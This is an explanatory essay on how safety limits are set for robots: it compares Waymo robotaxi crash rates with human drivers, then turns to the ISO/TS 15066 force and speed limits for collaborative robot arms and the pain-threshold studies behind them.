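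Most of these crashes were very minor. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car didn't have expensive sensors or a famous name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

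Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although this figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

Combining cities hardly distorts the comparison, even though Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers crash more often than in San Francisco. Applying each city's human crash rate to the miles Waymo drove there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

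The study is a preprint, and its researchers limit their conclusions to the cars and places they studied. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

### Companies that don't publish their mileage

Nobody can calculate comparable rates for other robotaxi companies, because they publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of the crashes in Cruise's reports to be worth reporting to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's and 19% of Zoox's. This doesn't show that Cruise's cars crashed more often, because a company could also have a high share of serious crashes if its cars had very few minor ones.

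*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares kinds of crashes instead of rates, so it does not need the missing mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort the crash descriptions from all companies into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of ADS crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the share among human drivers' crashes, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%.

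In rear-end crashes above a set level of severity, driverless vehicles were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the two are equally common. When Jang left out Waymo, the ratio of hitting to being hit was about one to seven, but so few crashes remained that the confidence interval ran from zero to nearly one to two.

These results suggest that driverless vehicles crash in different ways from human drivers, but they don't measure how often either crashes. Waymo accounts for 79% of the crashes even under Jang's broader definition of driverless operation, so the case that driverless fleets have fewer crashes is essentially about Waymo.

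### What we know about deaths

The federal reports for 2021 to 2024 contain no fatal crash involving a vehicle with this level of automation, but this is weak evidence that these vehicles have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about one fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of none.

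At the same human rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about six fatal crashes. Waymo reports three crashes with serious injury or death, but doesn't publish deaths separately. It says it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. If none of the three crashes was fatal, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. But if all three were fatal, a fleet with the human rate would do at least as well about 15% of the time.

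This calculation assumes that the human rate from the earlier study also applies to Waymo's later miles and to Atlanta. It shows why the number of deaths matters, and why a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury *or* death doesn't imply a 95% reduction in deaths.

### Counting the same crashes on both sides

A fair comparison needs a human baseline that covers the same events. Robotaxi companies have had to report scratches that most drivers would never mention to the police. If Teoh and colleagues had compared all 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymo cars with the human police reports, Waymo's rate would have been about 83% higher than the human rate. If they had kept only the 25 crashes they were sure a reasonable person would report, it would have been 88% lower. They also included the doubtful cases, which gave a rate 68% lower.

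Their choice depends on judgement, but they tested it against another part of the reports. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes they considered too minor to report, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clear ones. Even many of the clear cases showed no sign of police involvement, which suggests that their count for Waymo was, if anything, too high.

Waymo instead corrects the human figures. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo divides the number of reported ones by 0.68:

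corrected human rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share not reported)

Correcting for under-reporting raises the human rate of injury crashes by 47%. The correction is a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ between cities, but without it Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% instead of 82%.

The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles involved in them. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is no worse than they are, but it would seem twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. Waymo and IIHS therefore both count vehicles in crashes when they calculate the human rate.

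Company-written descriptions can introduce another bias. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. Jang's language model classified only seven of these correctly, even though he had instructed it to ignore fault and judge from the contact alone. He concluded that the model had followed the companies' wording, and he used the recorded contact points for his main result. Human readers like those at IIHS may be less easily misled, but they depended on the same descriptions.

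### Comparing driving in the same places

Some streets are more dangerous than others, even within one city. Waymo starts with crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. IIHS uses whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figures include Oakland and other places that Waymo's cars did not serve at the time. The two baselines for injury crashes differ substantially.

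| City | Human rate per million miles, Waymo | Human rate per million miles, IIHS | Waymo's reduction, by its own estimate | Waymo's reduction, from IIHS figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% | No Waymo injury crashes |

In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is more than five times as high as the institute's. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from location. But the institute also counts fewer of Waymo's injuries, because it leaves out cases such as someone complaining of pain and then walking away. This partly offsets the effect of its lower baseline, and in Phoenix and Los Angeles the institute's independent figures are more favourable to Waymo than Waymo's own.

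The human baseline matters most for small groups, such as cyclists. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's page reports 9 crashes with injured cyclists, 86% fewer than the 65 expected of human drivers. That expected number implies a human rate nearly five times the one in the IIHS study. Waymo's cars may well drive where cyclists are unusually common, but judging whether cyclists are safer requires examining how the baseline was adjusted for this, as well as the 86% reduction.

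Neither study can adjust for everything. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that IIHS counted occurred on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Crashes at those speeds tend to be less severe. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from slower streets, because nobody publishes how many miles people and robotaxis drive at each speed limit.

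### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt, but a robotaxi is often empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Property damage was the only reported harm in 25 of those 31 crashes (81%), compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board.

Jang estimated how much empty vehicles affect the comparison across companies. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes he compared, against 66% of the human ones. The driverless share rose to 44% when he counted only vehicles with passengers, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap in severity. The estimate is rough because passenger trips may use different streets from empty ones.

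Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which an airbag opened fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction.

Empty miles also matter when we ask how much harm a trip causes. Suppose a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile that replaces someone's own driving. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate per mile, the two miles together carry 36% of the risk. The reduction per trip is then 64% instead of 82%. (Human taxi drivers also travel empty, so the adjustment would be smaller for trips that replace a taxi.)

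### Which cars and which drivers

Robotaxis are newer than most cars, so some of their advantage could come from the vehicle itself. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall human-driven fleet. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. The newer cars therefore accounted for little of the difference, though Waymo took part in the study.

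*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains how a new vehicle's safety features could hide a computer driver's poor performance. Suppose people in ordinary cars have 10 crashes per million miles, and automatic emergency braking reduces this to 8. A company then adds a computer driver that raises the rate to 9. The company can advertise a 10% improvement on ordinary cars, although a person would drive the same vehicle more safely. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. The insurance comparison makes it unlikely that this explains Waymo's results, but regulators should check for it at companies that claim smaller improvements.

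Which human drivers to compare robotaxis with is harder to settle. A comparison with all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, shows what happens when robotaxis replace the driving people actually do. Testing whether a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person requires a stricter baseline.

Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cause half of all injury crashes but drive only 10% of the miles. Everyone else would then crash at 56% of the average rate, and Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 68% when compared with them. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if they crashed less than a fifth as often as the average driver. These figures for impaired and distracted drivers are invented, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

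For individual crashes, Waymo compares its system with an imaginary driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON, by simulating how each would respond to the same dangerous situation. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

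Such tests can reveal avoidable crashes before many people have died, but their results depend on the simulation and on which crashes the engineers choose. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, also objects that the NIEON model covers only how a driver responds once a conflict is visible. A careful driver in place of the town's shuttle, approaching a parked van beside a school, would slow down before a child appeared. A model that starts when the child becomes visible leaves out this precaution.

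The comparison is therefore imperfect, but Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is large enough that it would remain after any single correction considered here. A company that seemed 10% safer than human drivers could easily seem less safe if the comparison used another city, newer cars or more careful drivers. Koopman and Widen report that death rates per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

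### Why a good average may not be enough

Even if the comparison is fair and Waymo does reduce total harm, the total doesn't show who suffers the remaining harm. A positive risk balance, for example, permits additional pedestrian deaths if enough car occupants survive. Koopman and Widen imagine a more extreme case in which a fleet halves road deaths, but all the people it harms are children getting on or off school buses.

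Someone who cares only about total harm will accept even this outcome, because refusing it means that more people die. Koopman and Widen reply that a society can reasonably protect people from being made worse off by a technology they did not choose. Their preferred rule would require both lower total harm and no substantially higher risk for any identifiable group.

The available data don't show such a shift at Waymo. According to its page, crashes with injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell by more than 80%. However, these categories are too broad to reveal a higher risk to wheelchair users or road workers. Nobody can calculate a group's crash rate unless the group is large and its members appear in the crash reports.

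Families for Safe Streets, a group of people affected by traffic violence, has proposed that driverless cars should be ten times safer than human drivers on average and no less safe in any operating condition. Waymo is about 19 times safer than the human baseline for crashes with serious injury or death, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, and the true factor could be less than seven. For all injury crashes, the factor is 5.6, and Waymo would fail the ten-times requirement, so the rule needs to specify which harm it covers.

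The second part is attractive because it stops excellent performance on sunny afternoons from offsetting danger in fog, but it is difficult to test. Suppose a car has exactly half the human crash rate in each of 20 conditions, and the test is long enough that human drivers would be expected to crash twice in each. The car will have more than two crashes in at least one condition about 81% of the time by chance. A regulator could require strong evidence of a higher crash rate before acting, but would then miss some real problems in rare conditions.

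A fleet with a low average crash rate can also include cars that drive negligently. If a robotaxi runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk, the company's low crash rate doesn't excuse the death. Koopman and Widen point out that a person who saves 1,000 lives isn't then allowed to kill someone. They want companies to meet the same standard of care as human drivers, and to be held responsible for a computer driver's negligence.

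Courts could apply this standard without banning the fleet, just as a hospital may pay compensation for one negligent operation and continue to operate on other patients. The comparison is imperfect because every car in a fleet uses much the same software, so one negligent decision may show that thousands of other cars would do the same, while a surgeon's mistake doesn't normally show that every other surgeon will make it.

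Average crash rates are also a less reliable guide to future crashes because the cars share software. A faulty update could cause many severe crashes before the company withdraws it, and a power cut that disables traffic lights could disrupt hundreds of cars at once. Koopman and Widen warn that forecasts assuming crashes are independent don't account for these risks. Waymo's figures also combine all its software versions since driverless operation began, so they describe past versions better than future ones.

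Koopman and Widen worried that robotaxis could brake so unexpectedly that other drivers would keep hitting them from behind, while the company blamed those drivers. This older concern now seems less serious. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars in two-vehicle crashes. The confidence interval just includes no difference, so the improvement is uncertain, but there is no sign in the data of the doubled rate in Koopman and Widen's example.

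### More driving and fewer bus passengers

Koopman also wants to measure harm per inhabitant, because cheap robotaxis could lead people to travel more or to give up public transport, which is safer per passenger mile.

Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its safety benefit. The calculation is actually more favourable to Waymo than that for people who switch from driving. Each human mile it replaces prevents 82% of a human mile's injury-crash risk, and each additional mile adds 18%:

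additional miles needed to cancel the benefit = 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or about 4.6 for every mile replaced

But a trip that replaces a train journey doesn't prevent any car crashes, so all of its miles count as additional. The result for a city depends on how its residents travelled before. One reader of Koopman's essay pointed out that additional trips also have value. If the shuttle lets an elderly man visit his wife in hospital every day instead of once a week, a measure of harm per inhabitant will include only the extra risk.

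### RAND's case against waiting

Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. According to Koopman and Widen, the RAND report popularised the idea that cars only 10% better than human drivers should be deployed.

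About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. As a simplified example, suppose driverless cars replace a quarter of all driving, which accounts for about 10,000 of those deaths. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 1,000 lives a year. Waiting ten years for cars that are 90% safer would therefore result in 10,000 deaths that the earlier cars would have prevented.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how the early cars improve after deployment. If they improve at least as fast on the road as they would in testing, waiting gains nothing. But suppose early deployment left them permanently only 10% safer than human drivers, for instance because companies lost the incentive to improve them. The better cars available after a ten-year wait would then save 8,000 more lives each year, and within 15 months would make up for the lives lost by waiting. The argument for deploying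 early holds only if early deployment doesn't delay later improvements very much.

It also depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. Demonstrating even a 20% reduction in deaths takes about 5 billion miles of driving, as calculated in the previous section, and no company can drive that far before release. A regulator who approves cars because they are *predicted* to be 10% safer may be approving cars that are worse than human drivers.

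Early crashes can also delay the technology, so a company that launches too soon may postpone the benefits it hoped to bring. Teoh and colleagues believe two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and close driverless programmes. The first was Uber's fatal collision in 2018. In the second, in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

These objections are much weaker against a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes. Taking Waymo's cars off the road until they were perfect would very probably cause more injuries. But RAND compares deployment with waiting, and regulators have other options. They can let the fleet continue but require the company to fix a particular behaviour, keep its cars away from certain places, or stop expanding until it has fixed the behaviour.

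### What the public demands

Koopman and Widen summarize a study by Liu and colleagues as finding that people might tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. "Tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" resemble the upper and lower limits in the ALARP rule, so the study doesn't imply that people would reject everything below a hundredfold improvement.

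Waymo's position on this scale depends on the kind of crash. Its cars are about 3 times as safe as human drivers for crashes that people would report to the police, 5.6 times for injury crashes, and 19 times for crashes with serious injury or death. They would meet the lower demand on both injury measures but not on police-reportable crashes, and would not meet the higher demand on any measure.

Turning either number directly into law would be a mistake. If a city banned a fleet that was five times as safe as human drivers because residents wanted it to be a hundred times as safe, the residents would still share the roads with human drivers. The relevant comparison is with what would replace the robotaxis, and few people have this in mind when a researcher asks them how many times as safe as human drivers robotaxis should be.

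Demanding that a self-driving car be much safer than the average human driver can be rational. Someone who never drives drunk or looks at her phone already faces less risk than the average driver, so a car only slightly safer than average could put her at more risk. People may also ask for a large margin because they expect companies to exaggerate. If a car advertised as five times as safe might really be only twice as safe, it is reasonable for someone who wants twice the safety to demand five times.

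Opinions also have political effects, whether or not they are justified. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. Smart Cities Dive quotes a statement in which its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, argued for judging the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by overreactions to "a single viral video".

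Koopman thinks the industry's faith in such statistics is misplaced. He imagines that driverless cars reduce annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a car that was speeding through a red light. He expects the children's deaths to dominate the headlines, and thinks they should. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that people would be right to demand that the cars be fixed immediately, though not that we should prefer the 40,000 deaths.

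Surveys are most useful for learning which harms people object to and why. The answers can help a regulator decide which limits to set, but they are a poor guide to the exact number for each limit, since most respondents have never had to choose between a robotaxi and the human driver it would replace.

### School buses, construction zones and fire engines

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo issued recalls over how its robotaxis behaved around school buses and in construction zones, even though its published crash rates remained far below the human baseline.

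A fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still have a dangerous fault. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 67 injury crashes, which is Waymo's rate. Its cars also pass stopped school buses illegally 1,000 times a year, and a child is in the way in one of every 2,000 cases. The fleet will hit a child about once every two years. This adds less than 1% to its injury crashes, so the overall reduction compared with human drivers remains 82%. A regulator who looks only at the crash rate won't notice the problem until a child is hurt, and may not notice it even then because the rate barely changes.

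Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so a fair comparison would count violations per bus encountered. Even if robotaxis passed stopped buses less often than people do, there would be a good case for a recall. It is nearly impossible to stop every human driver from doing this, but a company can correct its whole fleet with one software update, if the update works. That makes it hard to justify continuing to impose the risk.

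A behaviour can also be unsafe without causing a crash. When robotaxis obstructed San Francisco's firefighters in the 74 incidents described earlier, the people most at risk were probably those waiting for help. Waymo points out that its crash figures include collisions with its stopped cars, but they don't include patients who die because a stopped car delayed their ambulance.

Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots". His examples include driving into floodwater, blocking the driveway of a fire station and entering a police scene where officers have drawn their weapons. He also argues that the industry already accepts this way of thinking. When companies boast that computers never drive drunk, they single out one unacceptable behaviour in human drivers, so they can't object when others do the same with robotaxis.

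People may overreact to such cases, because with hundreds of millions of miles driven and phone cameras everywhere, they will always find some pattern. A useful hot spot must be something engineers can define in advance and count, such as stopped school buses passed per 1,000 encountered. A collection of embarrassing videos doesn't meet this standard, though it may justify starting a count.

A fleet's average injury rate doesn't show whether a car drove safely in a particular crash. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Investigators can ask whether the car should have been travelling more slowly near a school, although their findings about one crash can't show whether the fleet as a whole is safer than human drivers.

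Recalls require an identifiable defect, so they can miss cars that drive badly in general. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Crashes would increase, but regulators might find no single fault to justify a recall, and only a comparison of crash rates would reveal the problem.

Regulators therefore need crash-rate limits to detect generally poor driving, and separate limits on particular behaviour to detect specific defects. Teoh and colleagues, whose IIHS study is the best independent evidence in Waymo's favour, write that a low crash rate "does not mean an L4 deployment is 'safe'" (an L4 vehicle needs no human driver within its operating conditions). Waymo also says that its crash comparisons are not meant to establish that its cars are safe enough, and relies on a separate safety case for that claim.

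## Limits for robots that touch people

A driverless car should not touch anyone, so its limits concern how often it does. Suppose a workshop buys a robot arm to pass parts to a mechanic. The arm will bump her eventually, perhaps every day, so a limit of one contact in a million hours would be pointless. The workshop instead needs a limit on how hard the arm may press or strike her.

Such a limit restricts how severe a contact can be, but not how likely it is. It is much easier to test than a limit on probability, because engineers can put a measuring device where the mechanic's hand would be and let the arm hit it, instead of waiting thousands of hours for an incident.

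### The rules for industrial robots

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. The robot can stand still while someone is near, let the person guide it by hand, keep its distance by slowing down or stopping, or limit its force so that a collision does little harm. Only the last method, called power and force limiting, relies on limits for collisions.

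ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for companies that install industrial robots, has since incorporated the specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new texts and found that installers must now measure the forces and pressures of contacts. The limits are in an annex that is formally informative, not binding, although the binding text refers to it.

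According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the limits are the same as in 2016, but the new standard now treats only particular applications as collaborative, rather than robots themselves. Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots illustrated the reason in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asking whether a "wimpy" robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife.

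### Clamping and impact

If the arm presses the mechanic's hand against a table, the hand can't move away, and the force may last until someone frees it. The standard calls this quasi-static contact. In transient contact, the arm knocks her hand in open space, the hand recoils, and contact ends in less than half a second. Human tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one, so the specification sets the limits for impact at least twice as high as those for clamping. For a hand, the limits are 140 newtons (N) for clamping, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 280 N for impact.

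The limits also depend on the body part, because pain sensitivity varies with the density of nerve endings and the bone and soft tissue under the skin. The clamping limit is 65 N for the face and 220 N for the thigh.

### From a force to a speed

Engineers can't tell in advance what force a moving arm will exert on a hand, but they can program its speed. The specification connects the two by treating a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the arm and the hand, and the spring is the hand's soft tissue. The tissue is under the greatest load when the arm and the hand are moving at the same speed. At that moment it has absorbed this much energy:

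½ × reduced mass × speed² = force² ÷ (2 × stiffness)

Solving for the speed gives the limit:

permitted speed = force limit ÷ √(reduced mass × stiffness)

The reduced mass combines the two masses and is always smaller than the lighter one:

reduced mass = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ mass of body part + 1 ÷ effective mass of robot)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for a hand, which are a stiffness of 75 N/mm, an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a clamping limit of 140 N. The clamping limit has to be doubled for an impact. The robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 12 kg.

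reduced mass = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 0.6 + 1 ÷ 12) = 0.571 kg

permitted speed = 280 ÷ √(0.571 × 75,000) = 1.35 metres per second

The same arm would have to move more slowly near other parts of the body:

| Body part | Clamping limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Permitted speed, with the limit doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.22 m/s |
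| Thigh | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.61 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.33 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.26 m/s |

The hand and the chest have the same force limit, but a robot arm may hit the hand more than twice as fast as the chest because the hand is light and gives way. The lower leg counts as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a person standing on that leg can't pull it back.

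Reducing a robot arm's mass raises its permitted speed more for contact with heavy body parts than with light ones. Halving the arm's effective mass to 6 kg raises the limit from 0.58 to 0.78 m/s for the chest, but only from 1.35 to 1.38 m/s for the hand.

The calculation assumes that the hand is free to move. If the hand is resting against a table, it behaves as if infinitely heavy, and the reduced mass becomes the robot's full 12 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 N, the permitted speed is then 0.15 m/s, a ninth of the speed for a free hand. Zanella and colleagues recommend using this calculation wherever clamping is possible. They point out that the specification lowers the force limit for clamping but doesn't change the masses in the formula.

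They also criticise the rule for estimating the robot's effective mass, because the true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. The rule often overestimates the mass, which makes the robot needlessly slow, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and permits too high a speed.

### Where the limits come from

Researchers at the University of Mainz measured how much pressure it takes to cause pain. According to DGUV, the German accident insurance organisation behind the project, they tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, 57 of them men, at 29 points on the body. A machine pressed a small probe against each point with steadily increasing force until the person reported the first slight pain. Pain thresholds differed greatly from person to person.

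*ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a trade association's summary, credits the Mainz study with the specification's limits in general. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) says the study supports only the pressure limits for clamping by a fairly narrow, "semi-sharp" part. The limits for impacts and blunt surfaces, including the 140 N in the calculation above, are provisional estimates from older literature.

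Behrens and colleagues, mostly at the Fraunhofer institute or the university in Magdeburg, set out to replace these estimates. They tested 112 healthy people of working age at 28 points on the body, though no one took every test. For clamping, they used a hand-cranked press that the participant could release with a switch. For impacts, they swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg against the body, a little faster each time, until the participant said it hurt. Participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before the blow.

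Many of the resulting limits are much lower than those in the specification. These are the values for impacts with a blunt surface:

| Body part | Specification, with the limit doubled | Magdeburg proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 90 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 200 N |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 260 N |
| Back of the hand | 280 N | 250 N |
| Palm | 280 N | 330 N |

The Magdeburg limit for the chest would reduce the permitted speed of the workshop's robot arm from 0.58 to 0.23 m/s. The specification's factor of two for impacts is about right on average, since Behrens and colleagues found a mean of 1.8 for blunt contact. But the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body, so doubling is too generous for some body parts.

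The Magdeburg researchers also question the Mainz pressure values. In a control group of 11 people, they used a probe of the same shape and found far lower pain thresholds at nearly every point. On the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 49 N/cm², compared with 335 N/cm² in Mainz. The group was small, but its values agree much better than the Mainz values with those measured on 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019). If the Mainz values are too high, the pressure limits based on them permit more pain than intended.

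### Whose pain counts

None of these studies tested children or people past working age, and the Magdeburg researchers excluded anyone whose medical condition could have caused complications or biased the results. They did not test the neck muscle because a blow there might damage important nerves, so they estimated its limit from the temple. They also did not test the chest muscle in women.

Women had lower pain thresholds than men at several points on the body. The Magdeburg limits assume a workforce that is 70% male. The impact limit for the breastbone would be about a third lower for an all-female workforce, according to the researchers' model.

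Both the Magdeburg limits and the specification's pressure limits for clamping correspond to the 75th percentile of pain thresholds. At the limit, therefore, 75% of people have already reached their pain threshold, and only the least sensitive quarter feel no pain. According to the fitted Magdeburg data, an impact of 280 N would hurt about 80% of people on the back of the hand and about half on the pad of the forefinger.

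Contact within the limits can therefore cause pain, although *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* states that contact "shall not result in pain or injury". The limits do better at preventing injury. None of the Magdeburg participants had any visible skin damage, and early studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain.

### Whether the onset of pain is the right level

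Behrens and colleagues ask whether pain is too strict a criterion, because limits based on it make robots slow. Permitted speed is proportional to permitted force, so a limit set at the onset of injury would let the workshop's arm hit a hand at about 4 m/s instead of 1.35 m/s. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, it took roughly four times as much force to cause the most pain participants could bear as to cause the first pain.

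There are good reasons to keep this margin. Researchers can ethically measure the onset of pain in volunteers, but most injury data come from corpses, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions. Zanella and colleagues point out that such data are a poor guide to when mild injuries begin in living people. The margin also protects workers who are more fragile than the volunteers.

The mechanic's employer gains most from a faster robot, but she is the one who gets hit. She might accept a rare accidental knock that stings for a moment, much as she accepts bumping into a workbench, but it would be unreasonable to expect her to accept one every few minutes, even if each was harmless. A workshop that needs higher speeds can use sensors to slow the arm when she approaches, so the question of which knocks are acceptable doesn't arise for most of the working day.

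### Repeated contact, falls and sharp tools

The force limits don't depend on how often contact happens, so an arm can comply whether it bumps a worker once a month or 200 times a shift. The pain studies measured single contacts, with a few repetitions, so they can't show whether 200 bumps a shift would injure her over several years. A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery*, which covers machines in general, classifies contacts by frequency as well as type. It also has a category for sliding contact, which can scrape the skin.

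The formula covers only the load on the tissue that the robot hits. At 1.35 m/s, the workshop's arm has about 11 joules of kinetic energy, and the hand absorbs only about 0.5 joules of it at the moment of greatest load. Most of the rest stays in the moving arm, and Zanella and colleagues warn that it can cause further movement after the impact. If the mechanic is standing on a ladder, a push that doesn't hurt could still make her fall. The Magdeburg tests could not reveal this danger because cushions and straps held the participants' bodies in place.

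A sharp tool concentrates force on a small area. A force of 140 N spread over 10 cm² produces a pressure of 14 N/cm², but on a screwdriver tip of 0.1 cm² it produces 1,400 N/cm², eight times the Magdeburg clamping limit for the back of the hand. The specification therefore rules out sharp contact, according to slides by Fraunhofer IFF (2019). If the arm has to carry a screwdriver, the workshop must cover the tip or keep people away from it.

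### Care robots and walking robots

The industrial standard doesn't cover every robot that touches people. Hartmann and colleagues list exclusions from ISO 10218-1:2025, the companion standard for robot manufacturers, including healthcare robots, service robots for the public, household products and equipment that lifts people. It also excludes applications with mobile platforms.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch objects, support a person's movements or carry people. In 2025, ISO was revising it to cover service robots more generally.

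Limits designed for accidental bumps are poorly suited to care work. A robot that lifts an 80 kg patient out of bed has to exert nearly 800 N, almost four times the clamping limit for the back. If it spreads this force over 1,000 cm², the pressure is only 0.8 N/cm², and nobody is hurt. But even low pressure can damage fragile skin if it lasts for hours, and a patient with numb feet may feel no pain. A care robot therefore needs limits on pressure and duration, based on measurements of the people it will serve.

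Walking robots can also fall over. An industrial arm usually becomes safer when it stops, but a two-legged robot that loses power may collapse onto someone. A part that drops half a metre reaches 3.1 m/s, more than five times the permitted speed for a 12 kg arm near someone's chest. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including those on legs. It was still a working draft in 2025, so manufacturers couldn't yet claim to meet it as a published standard.

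### Why the force sensor has to be correct

The workshop's arm stays within its safety limit only if its sensors and software work as specified, so safety depends on quality tests. If a sensor reads 10% too low, an arm programmed to stop at 140 N will press with about 156 N.

Even with an accurate sensor, a robot arm can react too late. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.15 m/s when it traps a hand against the table. It detects the contact at 50 N but takes another 10 milliseconds to start slowing down. In that time it travels 1.5 mm further, which adds about 112 N given the hand's stiffness and brings the total to about 162 N. For this reason, DGUV advises installers that force monitoring normally requires safe speed monitoring as well.

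The contact limit of 140 N determines how accurate and fast the sensing has to be. Without it, a tester could measure the sensor's error and the 10-millisecond delay but could not say whether either was acceptable.

The measuring device used in the final test can also cause errors. It contains a spring that imitates the body, and the springs in common devices don't always match the stiffness of the body part being tested. By the formula above, a device as stiff as a chest would show only 58% of the force on a hand in the same collision, so it could read 140 N when the force on a real hand would be about 240 N. DGUV publishes a conversion table to correct for such differences.

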